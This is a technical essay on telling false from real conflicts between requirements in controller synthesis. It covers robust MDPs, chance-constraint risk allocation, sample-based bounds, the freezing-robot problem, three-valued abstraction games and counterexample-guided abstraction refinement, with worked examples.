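With an s-rectangular set, finding the worst case means solving an ordinary MDP in which the adversary chooses the actions. A simple iteration solves it, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor, the weight below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes the common use of (s, a)-rectangular sets to the hardness of the general problem.

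A rectangular set that contains the true set is an over-approximation, so using it is sound. But the error it introduces compounds over time. If the robot needs three correct pairs in a row from the same bin, the true worst-case probability of success is 0.09³, while the rectangular set gives 0.01³, which is 729 times smaller.

At a 5% threshold, the conflict is approximation-induced, because the engineer knew that both draws came from one bin and the verifier ignored this. At 20%, even the correct calculation fails, since nobody can guarantee more than 9%. If the bin happens to be evenly mixed, though, the robot succeeds 25% of the time, so the conflict is false and ignorance-induced, and somebody would have to inspect the bin to resolve it. At 30%, the conflict is real, because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25.

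Some uncertainty sets are a compromise between fully general and rectangular ones. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) uses a model in which a few shared factors influence the transitions in many states, so the adversary varies the factors rather than each state separately. In a numerical comparison, this model gave a less pessimistic worst case than an s-rectangular set with the same uncertainty budget. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the idea to systems in which only some states share factors. Either model helps only if the engineer knows which states depend on each other.

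### Adding up risks that occur together

Many safety requirements tolerate a small probability of failure. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong, for example to 1%. Calculating that probability exactly requires knowing how the possible failures overlap. Boole's inequality gives an upper bound without this information, because the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. With ten requirements and a total limit of 1%, the engineer can guarantee staying within the limit by allowing each requirement a 0.1% probability of failure.

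Suppose a plant has to keep ten tanks from overflowing, with a total risk budget of 1% per day split equally among them. All ten pumps run on one power supply, which fails on 0.5% of days, and nothing else goes wrong. The tanks all overflow on the same days, so the total risk is 0.5%, which is within the budget. But each tank's own risk is also 0.5%, five times its 0.1% share, so the verifier rejects the plant. If every available policy relies on that power supply, the ten requirements look incompatible. As long as the failures always coincide, each tank could use the full 1% without the total going over budget.

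*Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) calls the equal split overly conservative, particularly when some constraints are perfectly correlated. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) reports a result by Chen and colleagues that Boole's inequality can be conservative even if the failures are independent and the engineer divides the budget as well as possible. For small risks, though, the inequality is only slightly conservative when failures are independent, and the large losses come from failures that occur together. With a total budget of 1%, ten independent requirements could each fail with probability 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or 0.1005%, which is hardly more than the 0.1% allowed by the equal split. With a budget of 50% the gap is wider, 6.7% against 5%, but few safety requirements allow that much risk.

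Dividing the budget unequally can allow safe policies that an equal split rejects. If one tank needs 0.5% and the other nine need 0.05% each, the total of 0.95% fits the budget, but an equal split would reject the first tank. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats risk as a resource that the planner allocates among the requirements to minimize cost, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) allocates it while the controller is running. Engineers still usually choose the equal split, because optimizing the shares together with the policy typically makes the problem intractable, according to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025). No allocation helps the plant with a single power supply, because ten shares of 0.5% add up to 5%.

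A single constraint on the worst of the ten quantities would help. The tanks are all safe exactly when the one closest to overflowing is safe, so the verifier can check that whichever tank is closest overflows on at most 1% of days. *Event Constrained Programming* notes that this constraint is equivalent to the original one and that some sample-based methods can handle it. *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016) instead corrects Boole's sum for overlaps that the sum would otherwise count several times. If nobody can calculate the overlaps, a fallback bound is available, but it is usually no better than Boole's for small risks or many constraints.

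For the plant, the conflict is approximation-induced, because the wiring diagram shows that the pumps share a power supply. The conflict would be ignorance-induced if the engineer knew only the ten separate failure rates, because the failures might then fall on ten different sets of days, and the total risk would really be 5%. When the failure rates add up to less than 1 and nobody knows anything about the overlaps, Boole's inequality gives the best possible bound.

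### Too few observations

An uncertainty set often comes from a limited number of trials. Suppose a delivery robot must deliver a package and must keep its probability of damaging anything below 2%. Staying at the depot satisfies only the second requirement. In tests, the best delivery policy failed 0.5% of the time, but the true rate might be higher. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference. With a confidence of at least 1 − β, the true rate after N independent trials is within

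ε = √(ln(2/β) / (2N))

of the observed rate. To certify a rate below 2% after observing 0.5%, the verifier needs ε to be at most 0.015. At 99% confidence, this takes about ln(200) / (2 × 0.015²), or 11,800 trials. With fewer, the verifier cannot approve any delivery policy, and the two requirements look incompatible.

Most of those trials are needed only because of the formula. If the true failure rate were 2%, the probability of three or fewer failures in 600 trials would be about 0.2%. A verifier that uses the exact binomial distribution can therefore be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 2% after three failures in 600 trials, which is also an observed rate of 0.5%. Hoeffding's inequality would put the upper limit at 7.1% on the same data, so the conflict is approximation-induced and a better formula is enough to remove it. After one failure in 200 trials, the conflict is ignorance-induced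 and only more trials can remove it, because a policy with a true failure rate of 2% would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) applies sampling to whole controllers. It considers systems with known linear dynamics and random disturbances of unknown distribution, such as a drone in gusty wind. Its method divides the possible states into regions and uses samples of the disturbance to calculate an interval for each probability of moving from one region to another. These intervals, which come from a variant of the binomial calculation, are slightly wider than Hoeffding's for probabilities in the middle but much tighter for those near 0 or 1, because Hoeffding's margin is the same width whatever the observed rate.

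The regions and intervals form an interval MDP, a robust MDP in which each transition probability may lie anywhere in its interval. The algorithm then finds the policy with the highest guaranteed probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe region.

In the drone experiment, Badings and colleagues required a success probability of at least 0.75 over 64 time steps. They started with 25 samples and kept doubling up to 12,800. The guarantee first reached 0.75 at 3,200 samples and stayed above it from there. The drone and the wind were the same throughout, so a verdict of "infeasible" at 1,600 samples would have been false. They also built models that treated the observed frequencies as exact, and these gave guarantees much higher than the success rates in simulation. With intervals, the simulated success rates never fell below the guarantees.

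The simulations matter because the formal guarantee for the drone is weak. Each interval was allowed a 1% probability of error, and adding this up over thousands of intervals with Boole's inequality gives a bound of more than 100% on the total probability of error. A second experiment, in which a satellite had to dock with another while avoiding a third, used a stricter limit. To be 95% confident in the whole model, Badings and colleagues had to allow each interval an error probability of only about 8 in a billion. With 3,200 samples, the resulting controller had a guaranteed success probability of 0.56 but succeeded in 74% of simulations. A required success probability of 0.7 would therefore have looked infeasible, even though this controller apparently met it.

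Part of that gap comes from approximation. The same disturbance acts in every region, but an interval MDP is rectangular, which means the adversary can choose a different disturbance for each region and action. The version of the algorithm used for this result also merges states with similar success probabilities and assigns each group the lowest probability in it. With 20,000 samples, the version without merging ran out of memory on a computer with 64 gigabytes.

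The algorithm calculates both a guaranteed success probability and a highest possible one, and returns "unsatisfiable" only if even the highest falls short of the requirement. This avoids the common mistake of rejecting a requirement because the guaranteed probability is too low. If the requirement lies between the two probabilities, the algorithm draws more samples. An "unsatisfiable" result applies only to the model with its fixed regions and actions, so a finer division into regions might still reveal a controller that meets the requirement.

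### Plans that cannot react

In the dosing example, no fixed dose was safe for every clearance from 1 to 2.5. But a doctor who can measure the drug level can adjust the dose. Suppose the level settles within a day. A first dose of 15 gives a level between 6 and 15, which is never toxic, and the doctor can divide 15 by the measured level to find the clearance. From day two, the doctor can give 15 times the clearance, which holds the level at 15, midway between the limits of 10 and 20.

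The measurement can be off by up to a third in either direction, because a twofold range of clearance still leaves a guaranteed dose. But the policy cannot guarantee that the drug works on day one, so the conflict remains if the requirements apply from the start.

This conflict is ignorance-induced, but nobody has to study the patient in advance, because the policy gathers the missing information. The doctor has to choose the first dose before knowing the clearance, but can choose the later doses afterwards. *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* (Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues, 2004) builds this distinction into robust optimization by letting decisions that can wait until the uncertain data are known depend on those data. Finding the best rule for these later decisions is intractable in general, so engineers often allow only simple rules, such as a linear function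 of the data plus a constant. A simple rule is enough for the doctor, because the dose is 15 times the clearance.

Feedback helps even if there is no constant to learn. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a path that extends 2 metres to either side. At each step the wind pushes it sideways by up to 1 metre, and the robot can move sideways by any distance to compensate. If it has to choose all its moves in advance, the wind can push it up to 3 metres either way in three steps, so its possible positions cover 6 metres and don't fit on the 4-metre path. A fixed plan can avoid either edge by steering away from it, but not both. A robot with a position sensor can move back to the middle before each gust, so it is never more than 1 metre off. Better weather statistics might not help the fixed plan if the wind really can blow that hard.

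Badings and colleagues saw a similar difference in simulated spacecraft docking. They compared their controllers, which respond to the observed state, with another tool's methods that fix every move in advance. Under strong disturbances, their controllers stayed closer to the intended path, and one of the fixed-plan methods failed to produce a plan.

An uncertainty set can also make learning look useless. In an example from Grand-Clément, a system repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward, but nobody knows which is which. If the system must choose the same way each time, the best it can do is toss a coin. A policy that remembers the result of its first choice can choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coin-tossing policy guarantees a total reward of 2.37 and the learning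 policy 4.29.

Suppose a policy must guarantee at least 4. The learning policy does so only if the world model contains just the two original possibilities. Some theorems about robust MDPs require a convex uncertainty set, which must also contain every mixture of the two. In one mixture, each action leads to the good state half the time, whatever happened before, so there is nothing to learn and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the adversary can choose separately for the two actions and make both bad, so the guarantee falls to 0. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* notes that such sets always have an optimal policy that ignores the past. An engineer who relied on that result could conclude that memory is pointless, when it is pointless only because of the added models. This false conflict is approximation-induced,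 unlike the ignorance-induced one that comes from forbidding memory.

### The freezing robot

Robots that move through crowds face a false conflict between avoiding people and making progress, which *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a safe path usually exists.

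Uncertain predictions can make the robot freeze. If it predicts each person's path separately, the region where that person might be grows with time, until the regions together block every path. Several researchers therefore tried to improve the predictions or limit their uncertainty. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would otherwise walk. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, those paths leave no gap. Real people would move aside to let the robot through, but a planner that predicts each person independently of the robot cannot represent this. As with the bin of screws, the error is to treat things that depend on each other as if they were separate.

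As a remedy, Trautman tested a joint probability distribution over the paths of the robot and the people that accounts for people's tendency to make room. The planner takes the robot's path from this distribution. One version also allows for uncertainty about where each person is going. Trautman compared these planners with others in 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. The version with uncertain destinations performed about as well as humans steering the robot remotely, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

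Overcaution can be dangerous as well as inefficient. In one run that Trautman describes, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. Planners that assume independent paths aren't strictly sound either. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) argues that this assumption makes them prone to being either too cautious or too aggressive. Such planners are attractive because they are easy to compute. By contrast, one way of sampling joint plans for n people and robots over T steps needs on the order of 2^(2nT) samples, or about 10³⁰ when n is 5 and T is 10.

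The conflict is approximation-induced if the engineer has good evidence about how people react to the robot but leaves it out to save computation. If nobody knows how people will react, the conflict is ignorance-induced, and more computation will not help. In both cases, a planner that relies on cooperation omits people who don't step aside from its world model. This is sound only if such people are never there. The 488 runs cannot establish that, because they show only that the planner was safer on average in that dining hall.

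*TASC* (2026) also attributes freezing to planners that don't model how people make room for the robot. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the robot join a group of pedestrians heading in a suitable direction. A learned policy picks a point to follow, and a separate controller tracks it over short distances. They report less freezing and better safety and efficiency than the baseline planners, both on recordings of real pedestrians and in simulations where people respond to the robot.

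It is hard to tell how well such results carry over to real crowds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds report no tests at controlled densities or at densities beyond those used in development. The simulator in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) places 20 people in a 12-by-12-metre square, or about 0.14 per square metre, roughly a seventh of the highest density in the dining hall. The simulated people avoid each other but do not see or react to the robot. This prevents a robot from scoring well by forcing people out of its way, but it also means that stopping for a closed row of people may be the right decision in this simulator.

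## How can a false conflict be told from a real one?

When a robot stops in front of a closed row of people, its planner returns "no safe path" whether the conflict is real or false. A second calculation can partly settle which it is. The usual calculation resolves every doubt in the environment's favour. If the verifier repeats it with every doubt resolved in the controller's favour and the controller still fails, the pessimism of the abstraction did not cause the failure.

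### Solving the problem twice

In the doubling example, a number x must stay between 0 and 2, the controller chooses u = 0, 1 or 2, and the next value is 2x − u. In the pessimistic game, the controller chooses one action for a whole cell, and the environment then picks the concrete state within that cell. In the optimistic game, the controller picks the state as well as the action.

If the controller wins the pessimistic game, its policy works from every state in the cell, so the joint specification is feasible. If it loses the optimistic game, no policy works in the world model, because a controller with a working policy could win that game by picking the states the concrete system would pass through. The conflict is then real within the world model, though the model may be inaccurate. If the controller loses the pessimistic game but wins the optimistic one, the correct verdict is "unknown".

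With a single cell from 0 to 2, the verdict for the doubling example is "unknown" because the controller loses the pessimistic game but wins the optimistic one by picking x = 0.5 and u = 0 at every step. With two cells, it also wins the pessimistic game, so the verdict becomes "feasible".

In *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan prove that an abstract game always has one of these three outcomes. They also prove that a more precise abstraction can change an "unknown" verdict but never a definite one.

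The same test also classifies individual states. Suppose the controller can choose only u = 0 or 1, and the verifier divides the interval into four cells of width 0.5. In the two cells below 1, the controller wins the pessimistic game by choosing 0 in the lower cell and 1 in the upper one, which keeps x between 0 and 1. In the cell above 1.5, it loses even the optimistic game, because 2x − 1 is already more than 2. The cell between 1 and 1.5 is undecided. Choosing u = 1 there gives a value between 1 and 2, so in the pessimistic game the environment can pick a state that moves into the losing cell, but in the optimistic game the controller can pick x = 1.1, which moves to 1.2.

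Splitting the undecided cell at 1.25 settles its upper half, since every state there moves to the losing cell in one step. Each further split halves the undecided stretch. Every start above 1 actually loses, because the distance from 1 at least doubles at each step. The verifier needs three splits to prove this for a start at 1.1 and more for a start closer to 1. It eventually decides every starting point in this system, but this isn't true of all systems.

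### Refining only the undecided states

*An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (Mattila, Mo and Murray, 2015) turns this into an algorithm. The algorithm builds a pessimistic and an optimistic model on the same cells, sorts the cells into winning, losing and "maybe", and splits only the "maybe" cells. It stops when every starting state is winning or at least one is losing.

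Their pessimistic model is less conservative than the game above. It contains a transition from one cell to another if every state in the first cell has *some* control that leads into the second, so the control may depend on the exact state. Under this rule, the original doubling example passes with a single cell and no false conflict arises, because every x from 0 to 2 has an action that keeps it in that range. However, the rule is sound only if the controller can read x exactly, so it would not suit a robot with a coarse sensor.

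The rule can also miss a winning cell, because it requires a transition to end in a single cell. In the version with two actions, this happens with the states between 0 and 0.5, which spread out over the range from 0 to 1 and so cover two cells. Smaller cells don't help, because the next values always spread over twice the cell's width. De Alfaro and Godefroid's framework avoids this loss by letting a guaranteed transition end in a *set* of cells. Mattila and colleagues' algorithm would also avoid it here if it started with one cell and split it in two, because it would find the whole cell from 0 to 1 winning, and it never splits a winning cell again.

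Where to split a cell also matters. Neis (2008) summarizes a method by Luca de Alfaro and Pritam Roy in *Solving Games Via Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* and works through a game with seven states. The controller starts in state 1 and wants to reach state 7, and the environment moves whenever the game is in 2, 3 or 4. The controller can win from 5 and 6. From 3 the environment has to move to a state where the controller wins, but from 2 and 4 it can avoid this. As long as 2, 3 and 4 share a cell, the verdict is "unknown".

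The method picks an undecided cell at the edge of the winning region and splits off the states from which the controller can force its way in. Here it splits off state 3. The controller can move there from state 1, so this single split proves that the controller wins. States 2 and 4 stay together because the proof doesn't require separating them. When the requirement is to stay safe, the method works from the edge of the losing region instead, as it did with the split at 1.25 in the doubling example.

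*The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) describes a solver that applies the same idea to variables. It starts with only the variables that directly affect the error signal and lets all others change freely, then adds variables at the border between decided and undecided states. In practice, adding a variable usually makes many more states winning than the few that prompted the addition.

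### An early exit for real conflicts

When the conflict is real, a verifier that uses only a pessimistic abstraction keeps refining it and failing, because it can't show that refinement won't help. The optimistic game can show that the conflict is real, so the verifier can stop refining.

Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2014), in *AbsSynthe*, put that test first. Their tool looks for controllers for digital circuits. The environment sets some inputs, the controller sets the others, and an error signal must never switch on. The abstraction tracks only some of the circuit's memory bits. Each round goes as follows:

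1. The tool computes the states that are lost even in the abstraction that favours the controller. If the starting state is among them, it returns "not controllable" and exits.
2. Otherwise it computes the larger set of states that are lost in the abstraction that favours the environment. If the starting state is not among them, it returns "controllable".
3. If neither test succeeds, it takes one step backwards in the exact circuit from the states that it knows to be lost. If this adds no new lost states, the list is complete and the circuit is controllable. If it does, the tool keeps them, tracks one more memory bit and starts again.

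A circuit has finitely many memory bits, so in principle the tool always reaches an answer. In the worst case, it tracks every bit and solves the exact game.

For requirements with a numerical threshold, the two games give a lower and an upper bound instead of two verdicts. *Quantitative Analysis of Smart Contracts* (2018) shows that the true value of a game lies between the values of a lower and an upper abstraction, and that both approach it as the cells get smaller. De Alfaro and Roy (2006), in *Magnifying-Lens Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, compute these bounds for each region of a Markov decision process. If the threshold is above the upper bound, the conflict is real within the model. Badings and colleagues' algorithm for drones and satellites applied the same rule.

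### What the experiments measured

Mattila and colleagues compared their two-sided algorithm with TuLiP, a software package that divides the whole state space until the cells reach a minimum size chosen by the user. In their first test, a point moving in a rectangle had to keep returning home and had to visit a parking lot whenever it was signalled to. A controller existed, but TuLiP found one only when the minimum cell size was no larger than 0.2. A user who had chosen a larger size would have received a false conflict. The two-sided algorithm found a controller without needing a minimum size.

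The second test had a real conflict. According to the paper, the starting region lay in a part of the space that the system could never leave, and the goal lay outside it. TuLiP ran for 620 seconds and found no controller, but its output could not show whether no controller existed or the cells were too large. The two-sided algorithm proved in 25 seconds that none existed. This clearly illustrates the early exit, but it is only one small two-dimensional example.

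The larger experiment was less favourable to abstraction. Brenguier and colleagues tried four algorithms, two with abstraction and two without, on 534 benchmark circuits. With a limit of 500 seconds per circuit, they left fewer than 30 undecided. For the vast majority of circuits, the fastest algorithm was a plain exact calculation that used no abstraction and so could not produce a false conflict of this kind.

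Abstraction was faster on a family of circuits with a counter that the environment can increase and the controller must reset at the right moment. The circuits have a huge number of reachable states but a simple winning strategy. Brenguier and colleagues suspect that abstraction did poorly elsewhere partly because the circuit descriptions were too low-level to reveal any structure. Both sets of experiments measured running times, so they don't show how often a pessimistic verdict of "infeasible" is wrong in practice.

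### What a successful operator proves

If a human operator regularly steers a robot safely through crowds in which the planner finds no safe path, that is evidence against a real conflict. The evidence is limited because a conflict is real if the environment can make every policy fail, even if it did not do so during the operator's runs.

Suppose an operator drives a warehouse robot 300 times without breaking any requirement. If each run had a 1% chance of failure, the probability of 300 runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the runs were independent and typical. If the requirements tolerate failure in 1% of runs, this is good evidence that they are compatible. If they tolerate no failures, the record isn't enough to show compatibility, because an event that makes the operator fail may happen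 only once in 10,000 runs. Operators also tend to avoid driving in bad conditions, so the record leaves out the hardest cases.

For some requirements, no finite log is enough to tell a false conflict from a real one. The environment could make Kress-Gazit and Torfah's arbiter fail by forbidding access forever, and no log, however long, can show that a signal will never stay off permanently.

It also matters whether one policy achieved all the successes. Suppose a hundred patients with clearances from 1 to 2.5 all did well because doctors measured each patient's clearance and matched the dose to it. Their records show that every patient has a safe dose, but not that one dose is safe for all of them. Similarly, a human driver may rely on sounds or glances that the robot's sensors cannot detect, so a conflict that is false for the driver may be real for the robot.

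Records of the environment can support a firmer conclusion, that a conflict is real. If the hospital has accurately measured one patient with a clearance of 1.1 and another with 2.4, a single dose for both would have to be at least 24 and at most 22, so no policy that gives everyone the same dose can meet both requirements. The record is an under-approximation, meaning it includes only cases that occur in the environment, so a policy that fails on the record also fails in the environment.

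An engineer can also examine the environment's winning plan, called a counterstrategy. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe an interactive tool in which the user plays the robot against a hostile environment and sees where the specification fails. A user who keeps losing to behavior that no real environment would produce has reason to doubt the conflict. Since a full counterstrategy may be too large to read, some tools search instead for a countertrace, which is a single fixed sequence of inputs for which no sequence of outputs satisfies the specification. Countertraces are easier to compare with the real system, but they are hard to compute and do not always exist. Smallest conflicting subsets of the requirements also show engineers which requirements to examine.

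### Shrinking the uncertainty until the verdict changes

If the conflict might be due to ignorance, the engineer can shrink the uncertainty set step by step and rerun the verifier until it no longer reports a conflict. In the dosing example, this happens when the largest possible clearance is only twice the smallest. Either lowering the upper end of the range from 2.5 to 2 or raising the lower end from 1 to 1.25 is enough. The doctor then knows how precise a blood test must be to be worth ordering.

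If the verdict changes when the engineer narrows the interval, the policy still can't be used unless a measurement justifies the narrower range. For example, if the engineer shrinks the interval evenly around its midpoint, the first dose to pass is the 23.3 calculated earlier, but a patient whose clearance was really 1.05 would then reach a toxic level of about 22.

In some cases, shrinking the uncertainty set S never changes the verdict. If the robot that draws screws from a bin has to succeed 20% of the time, the verdict changes once the engineer knows that the share p of left-handed screws lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. If it has to succeed 30% of the time, the verdict stays the same however much S shrinks, because no value of p allows that success rate. In the notation used earlier, C({m}) is empty for every model m in S. If S contains the true system m*, then C({m*}) is also empty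 and the conflict is real.

The test can mislead if the verifier is imprecise. At a threshold of 5%, the robot failed only because the verifier chose the worst p separately for each draw. The robot would also pass if the range of p were narrowed to about 0.22 to 0.78, so the engineer might send somebody to inspect the bin when only a more precise calculation was needed.

The opposite can happen as well. The verifier that put every clearance from 1 to 2.5 into one category would return the same bounds however precisely the laboratory measured the patient. The engineer therefore has to vary both the range and the precision of the proof. For the dosing examples, the results are:

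| Situation | Narrower range, same verifier | Same range, more precise verifier |
|---|---|---|
| One patient, clearance between 1 and 2.5, exact bounds | Flips at a ratio of 2 | No change |
| One patient, clearance between 1.3 and 1.5, one coarse category | No change | Flips |
| One patient, clearance between 1 and 2.2, one coarse category | No change | Bounds improve to 22 and 20, but the verdict stays |
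| Many patients who really range from 1 to 2.5, one dose for all | Flips at a ratio of 2 | No change |

Improving the proof first makes sense because an imprecise verifier distorts the effect of new data. The two-sided test shows when to stop improving it. The optimistic game resolves every uncertainty caused by the cells in the controller's favor, but still lets the environment choose any world model that the evidence allows. If the controller loses even then, smaller cells cannot help, and the remaining options are to gather data or to allow a different kind of policy.

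The first and last rows of the table have the same test results, although the first conflict is ignorance-induced and the last is real. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the range describes one patient or many.

### Actions that the model leaves out

Even a conflict that survives all these tests may be false for the real system if the model omits something the system can do. In the doubling example with only u = 0 and 1, the controller loses the optimistic game from 1.3. If the real device can also apply u = 2, the controller can choose u = 1 to reach 1.6, then u = 2 to reach 1.2, and continue like this forever, so the conflict is false for the device even though the proof was correct for the model. Likewise, in the bin of screws example, no robot that draws blindly can succeed 30% of the time, but a robot with a camera could look for the right screw.

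Engineers often shorten the list of actions to speed up the search, which is safe when the aim is to approve a policy. To prove that no policy can meet the requirements, however, the model has to include every action and observation available to the real system, and only those environment behaviours that can really occur. A model that is sound for approving policies may therefore be unsuitable for proving infeasibility.

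The best solution is to make the optimistic game generous about the controller's abilities as well as about the cells, by letting the controller use any setting the hardware could produce and read the state exactly. If the controller still loses, the length of the action list was not the problem. For example, if u may be any number between 0 and 1, a start at 1.3 still loses, because u = 1 already pushes x down as far as possible, and only a stronger actuator would help. Mattila and colleagues' algorithm considers the whole continuous range of permitted controls, so a negative result applies to every control in that range. The drawback is that a controller with unrealistic abilities wins more optimistic games, which leaves the engineer with more "unknown" verdicts.

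No calculation can prove that the list of abilities is complete, because that is a claim about the device and its surroundings, but operators can disprove it, sometimes very quickly. In the model with two actions, a system that starts at 1.3 leaves the permitted interval within two steps whatever the controller does. If a real run from 1.3 is still inside the interval after two steps, the model is wrong, and the engineer may find the missing ability in the log of the operator's actions. If the environment can behave in more than one way, a single success may just be luck, so the engineer has to check whether the operator did anything that the model does not allow.

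## How does counterexample-guided refinement remove a false conflict?

If an overly coarse abstraction causes a conflict, making every cell smaller may remove the conflict but can create more cells than the verifier can handle. Often only a few cells cause the conflict, and counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) finds them from the environment's winning play. The verifier tries to repeat that play in the exact system and, if the attempt fails, splits the cell where it failed.

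### Replaying a path

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, set out the loop for verification, where the system is already finished and nobody has to find a policy. The only question is whether the system meets a requirement, so a single forbidden run is enough for a counterexample. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Build a first abstraction from the conditions in the program's text. Two concrete states share an abstract state if every condition, such as x < y, has the same truth value in both.
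2. Check the requirement in the abstraction. If it holds there, it also holds in the real system, and the procedure ends.
3. If it fails, take the abstract counterexample and replay it in the exact system. Begin with the real starting states in the path's first abstract state, work out which states they can reach in the second, and continue along the path. If any states are left at the end, the counterexample is real.
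4. If no states are left at some point, the counterexample is spurious. Split the last abstract state that the replay reached, and return to step 2.

An example with twelve states, numbered 1 to 12, illustrates the replay. The states are grouped in threes, and each group is one abstract state. The abstract counterexample passes through the four groups in order. In the exact system, the run can start in 1, 2 or 3 and go on to 4, 5 or 6, but in the third group it can reach only state 9, which has no transition to the fourth group. The abstraction allowed that last step because state 7 has such a transition, although no run from the start reaches 7. The refined abstraction therefore has to put 7 and 9 in different abstract states.

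State 8 could go on either side of the split, since no run reaches it and it doesn't lead to the fourth group. With many such states, there are many possible splits, and Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the one with the fewest new abstract states is NP-hard. Their tool always puts states like 8 together with states like 7. This makes splitting fast, but it may create more abstract states than necessary.

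Some counterexamples are loops. For example, a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the requirement is that it always turns red again. If the abstraction merges green and yellow into "go", it contains a run that stays in "go" forever. When the verifier replays this run, the real light is green on the first visit to "go", yellow on the second, and then turns red. A verifier can't replay a loop forever, but Clarke and colleagues prove that it only has to replay the loop a limited number of times. The limit depends on the number of concrete states in the loop's abstract states.

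"Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement" traces the idea of using counterexamples to refine an abstraction to a method by Kurshan, which either tracks a variable exactly or ignores it. The paper's method can instead divide a variable's values into a few groups, so each change to the abstraction is smaller.

### A processor design with 500 latches

Clarke and colleagues first tested their tool on five public benchmark designs. They compared it with the same model checker using a simpler reduction, which only drops variables that cannot affect the requirement. Running times were similar on the three easiest designs. On the hardest, a PCI bus, the new method was about four times as fast. The largest memory saving was on a design called "waterpress", where the checking itself needed almost 40 times less.

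The industrial test used a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified the design by hand from about 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600, but it still had about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements). Two of the best model checkers of the time could not verify it. The new tool initially simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables and found a previously unknown bug with three refinements. Each refinement responds to a spurious counterexample, so a tool without the replay step would have reported false alarms along with the real bug.

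This is good evidence that a few refinements can be enough for a large design, though it comes from only one. The experiments also concern a finished system, so the false alarms were about single runs, not whether any policy exists.

### When the counterexample is a strategy

When an engineer is looking for a policy, one bad run does not show that none exists, because the controller might have chosen differently. Showing that requires a counterstrategy, which gives the environment a response to every choice the controller could make. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) extends the refinement loop to this case by using counterstrategies as counterexamples. Earlier refinement methods for verification are the special case in which the controller never has a choice.

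In *Summary*, a short account of their paper, Dahrendorf (2008) explains how the replay works when the requirement is to avoid unsafe states. The verifier writes the counterstrategy as a tree, which has a branch for every action the abstraction allows at the controller's turns but needs only one planned response at each of the environment's turns. Each branch ends in an unsafe state or a state where the controller has no action left.

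The replay starts at the ends of the branches and works back to the root. At each point in the tree, the verifier keeps only the concrete states from which the environment could really carry out the rest of its plan:

- If it is the environment's turn, a state stays if the planned move can lead from it to a state that the verifier has kept further along.
- If it is the controller's turn, a state stays only if the tree has an answer to every action available there, and each of those actions can lead to a kept state.

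If no state is left at the root, the counterstrategy is spurious. The second rule also covers actions that the abstraction removed. If the controller can take such an action in a concrete state, the tree contains no response to it, and the verifier drops the state because the controller could escape from it.

The verifier then uses the states it dropped to split the cells. In cells where the environment moves, the verifier separates the kept states from the dropped ones. In cells where the controller moves, it also divides the dropped states by which action saves the controller.

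### Splitting the doubling example

In the doubling example, the verifier used one cell for all x from 0 to 2, and no choice of u was safe for the whole cell. The environment's tree has three branches, one each for u = 0, 1 and 2, and each branch ends outside the permitted interval. The next value is 2x − u, so the environment needs:

- x above 1 to defeat u = 0,
- x below 0.5 or above 1.5 to defeat u = 1,
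- x below 1 to defeat u = 2.

The first and third conditions contradict each other. No state is left at the root, so the counterstrategy is spurious.

Each branch by itself describes a real run. From x = 2, choosing u = 0 leads to 4, and from x = 0, choosing u = 2 leads to −2. A verifier that replayed the branches separately, as if they were paths, would therefore accept each one and report the conflict as real. The replay must check whether any single state supports the entire tree.

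The verifier splits the cell using Dahrendorf's rule, which separates any two states that have different safe actions. This gives five cells: the states below 0.5, those from 0.5 up to but not including 1, the single state 1, those above 1 and up to 1.5, and those above 1.5. Each cell now has an action that is safe in all of its states, so the controller wins.

Cutting the interval once, at 1, would have been enough. The verifier could then prove the original policy safe, with u = 0 in the lower half and u = 2 in the upper half, without changing either requirement. The automatic rule also produces a proof, but it uses more cells than necessary.

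If the device could apply only u = 0 or 1, the tree would lose its third branch, and every x above 1.5 would survive the replay. If the system may start at such an x, the conflict is real, and the loop would report it instead of splitting further.

The split at x = 1 helps only if the controller's sensor can distinguish values below 1 from values above it. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner extend the refinement loop to games with incomplete information, in which the controller's strategy can depend only on what it observes. Their abstraction tracks both the actual state and what can be inferred about it from the controller's observations.

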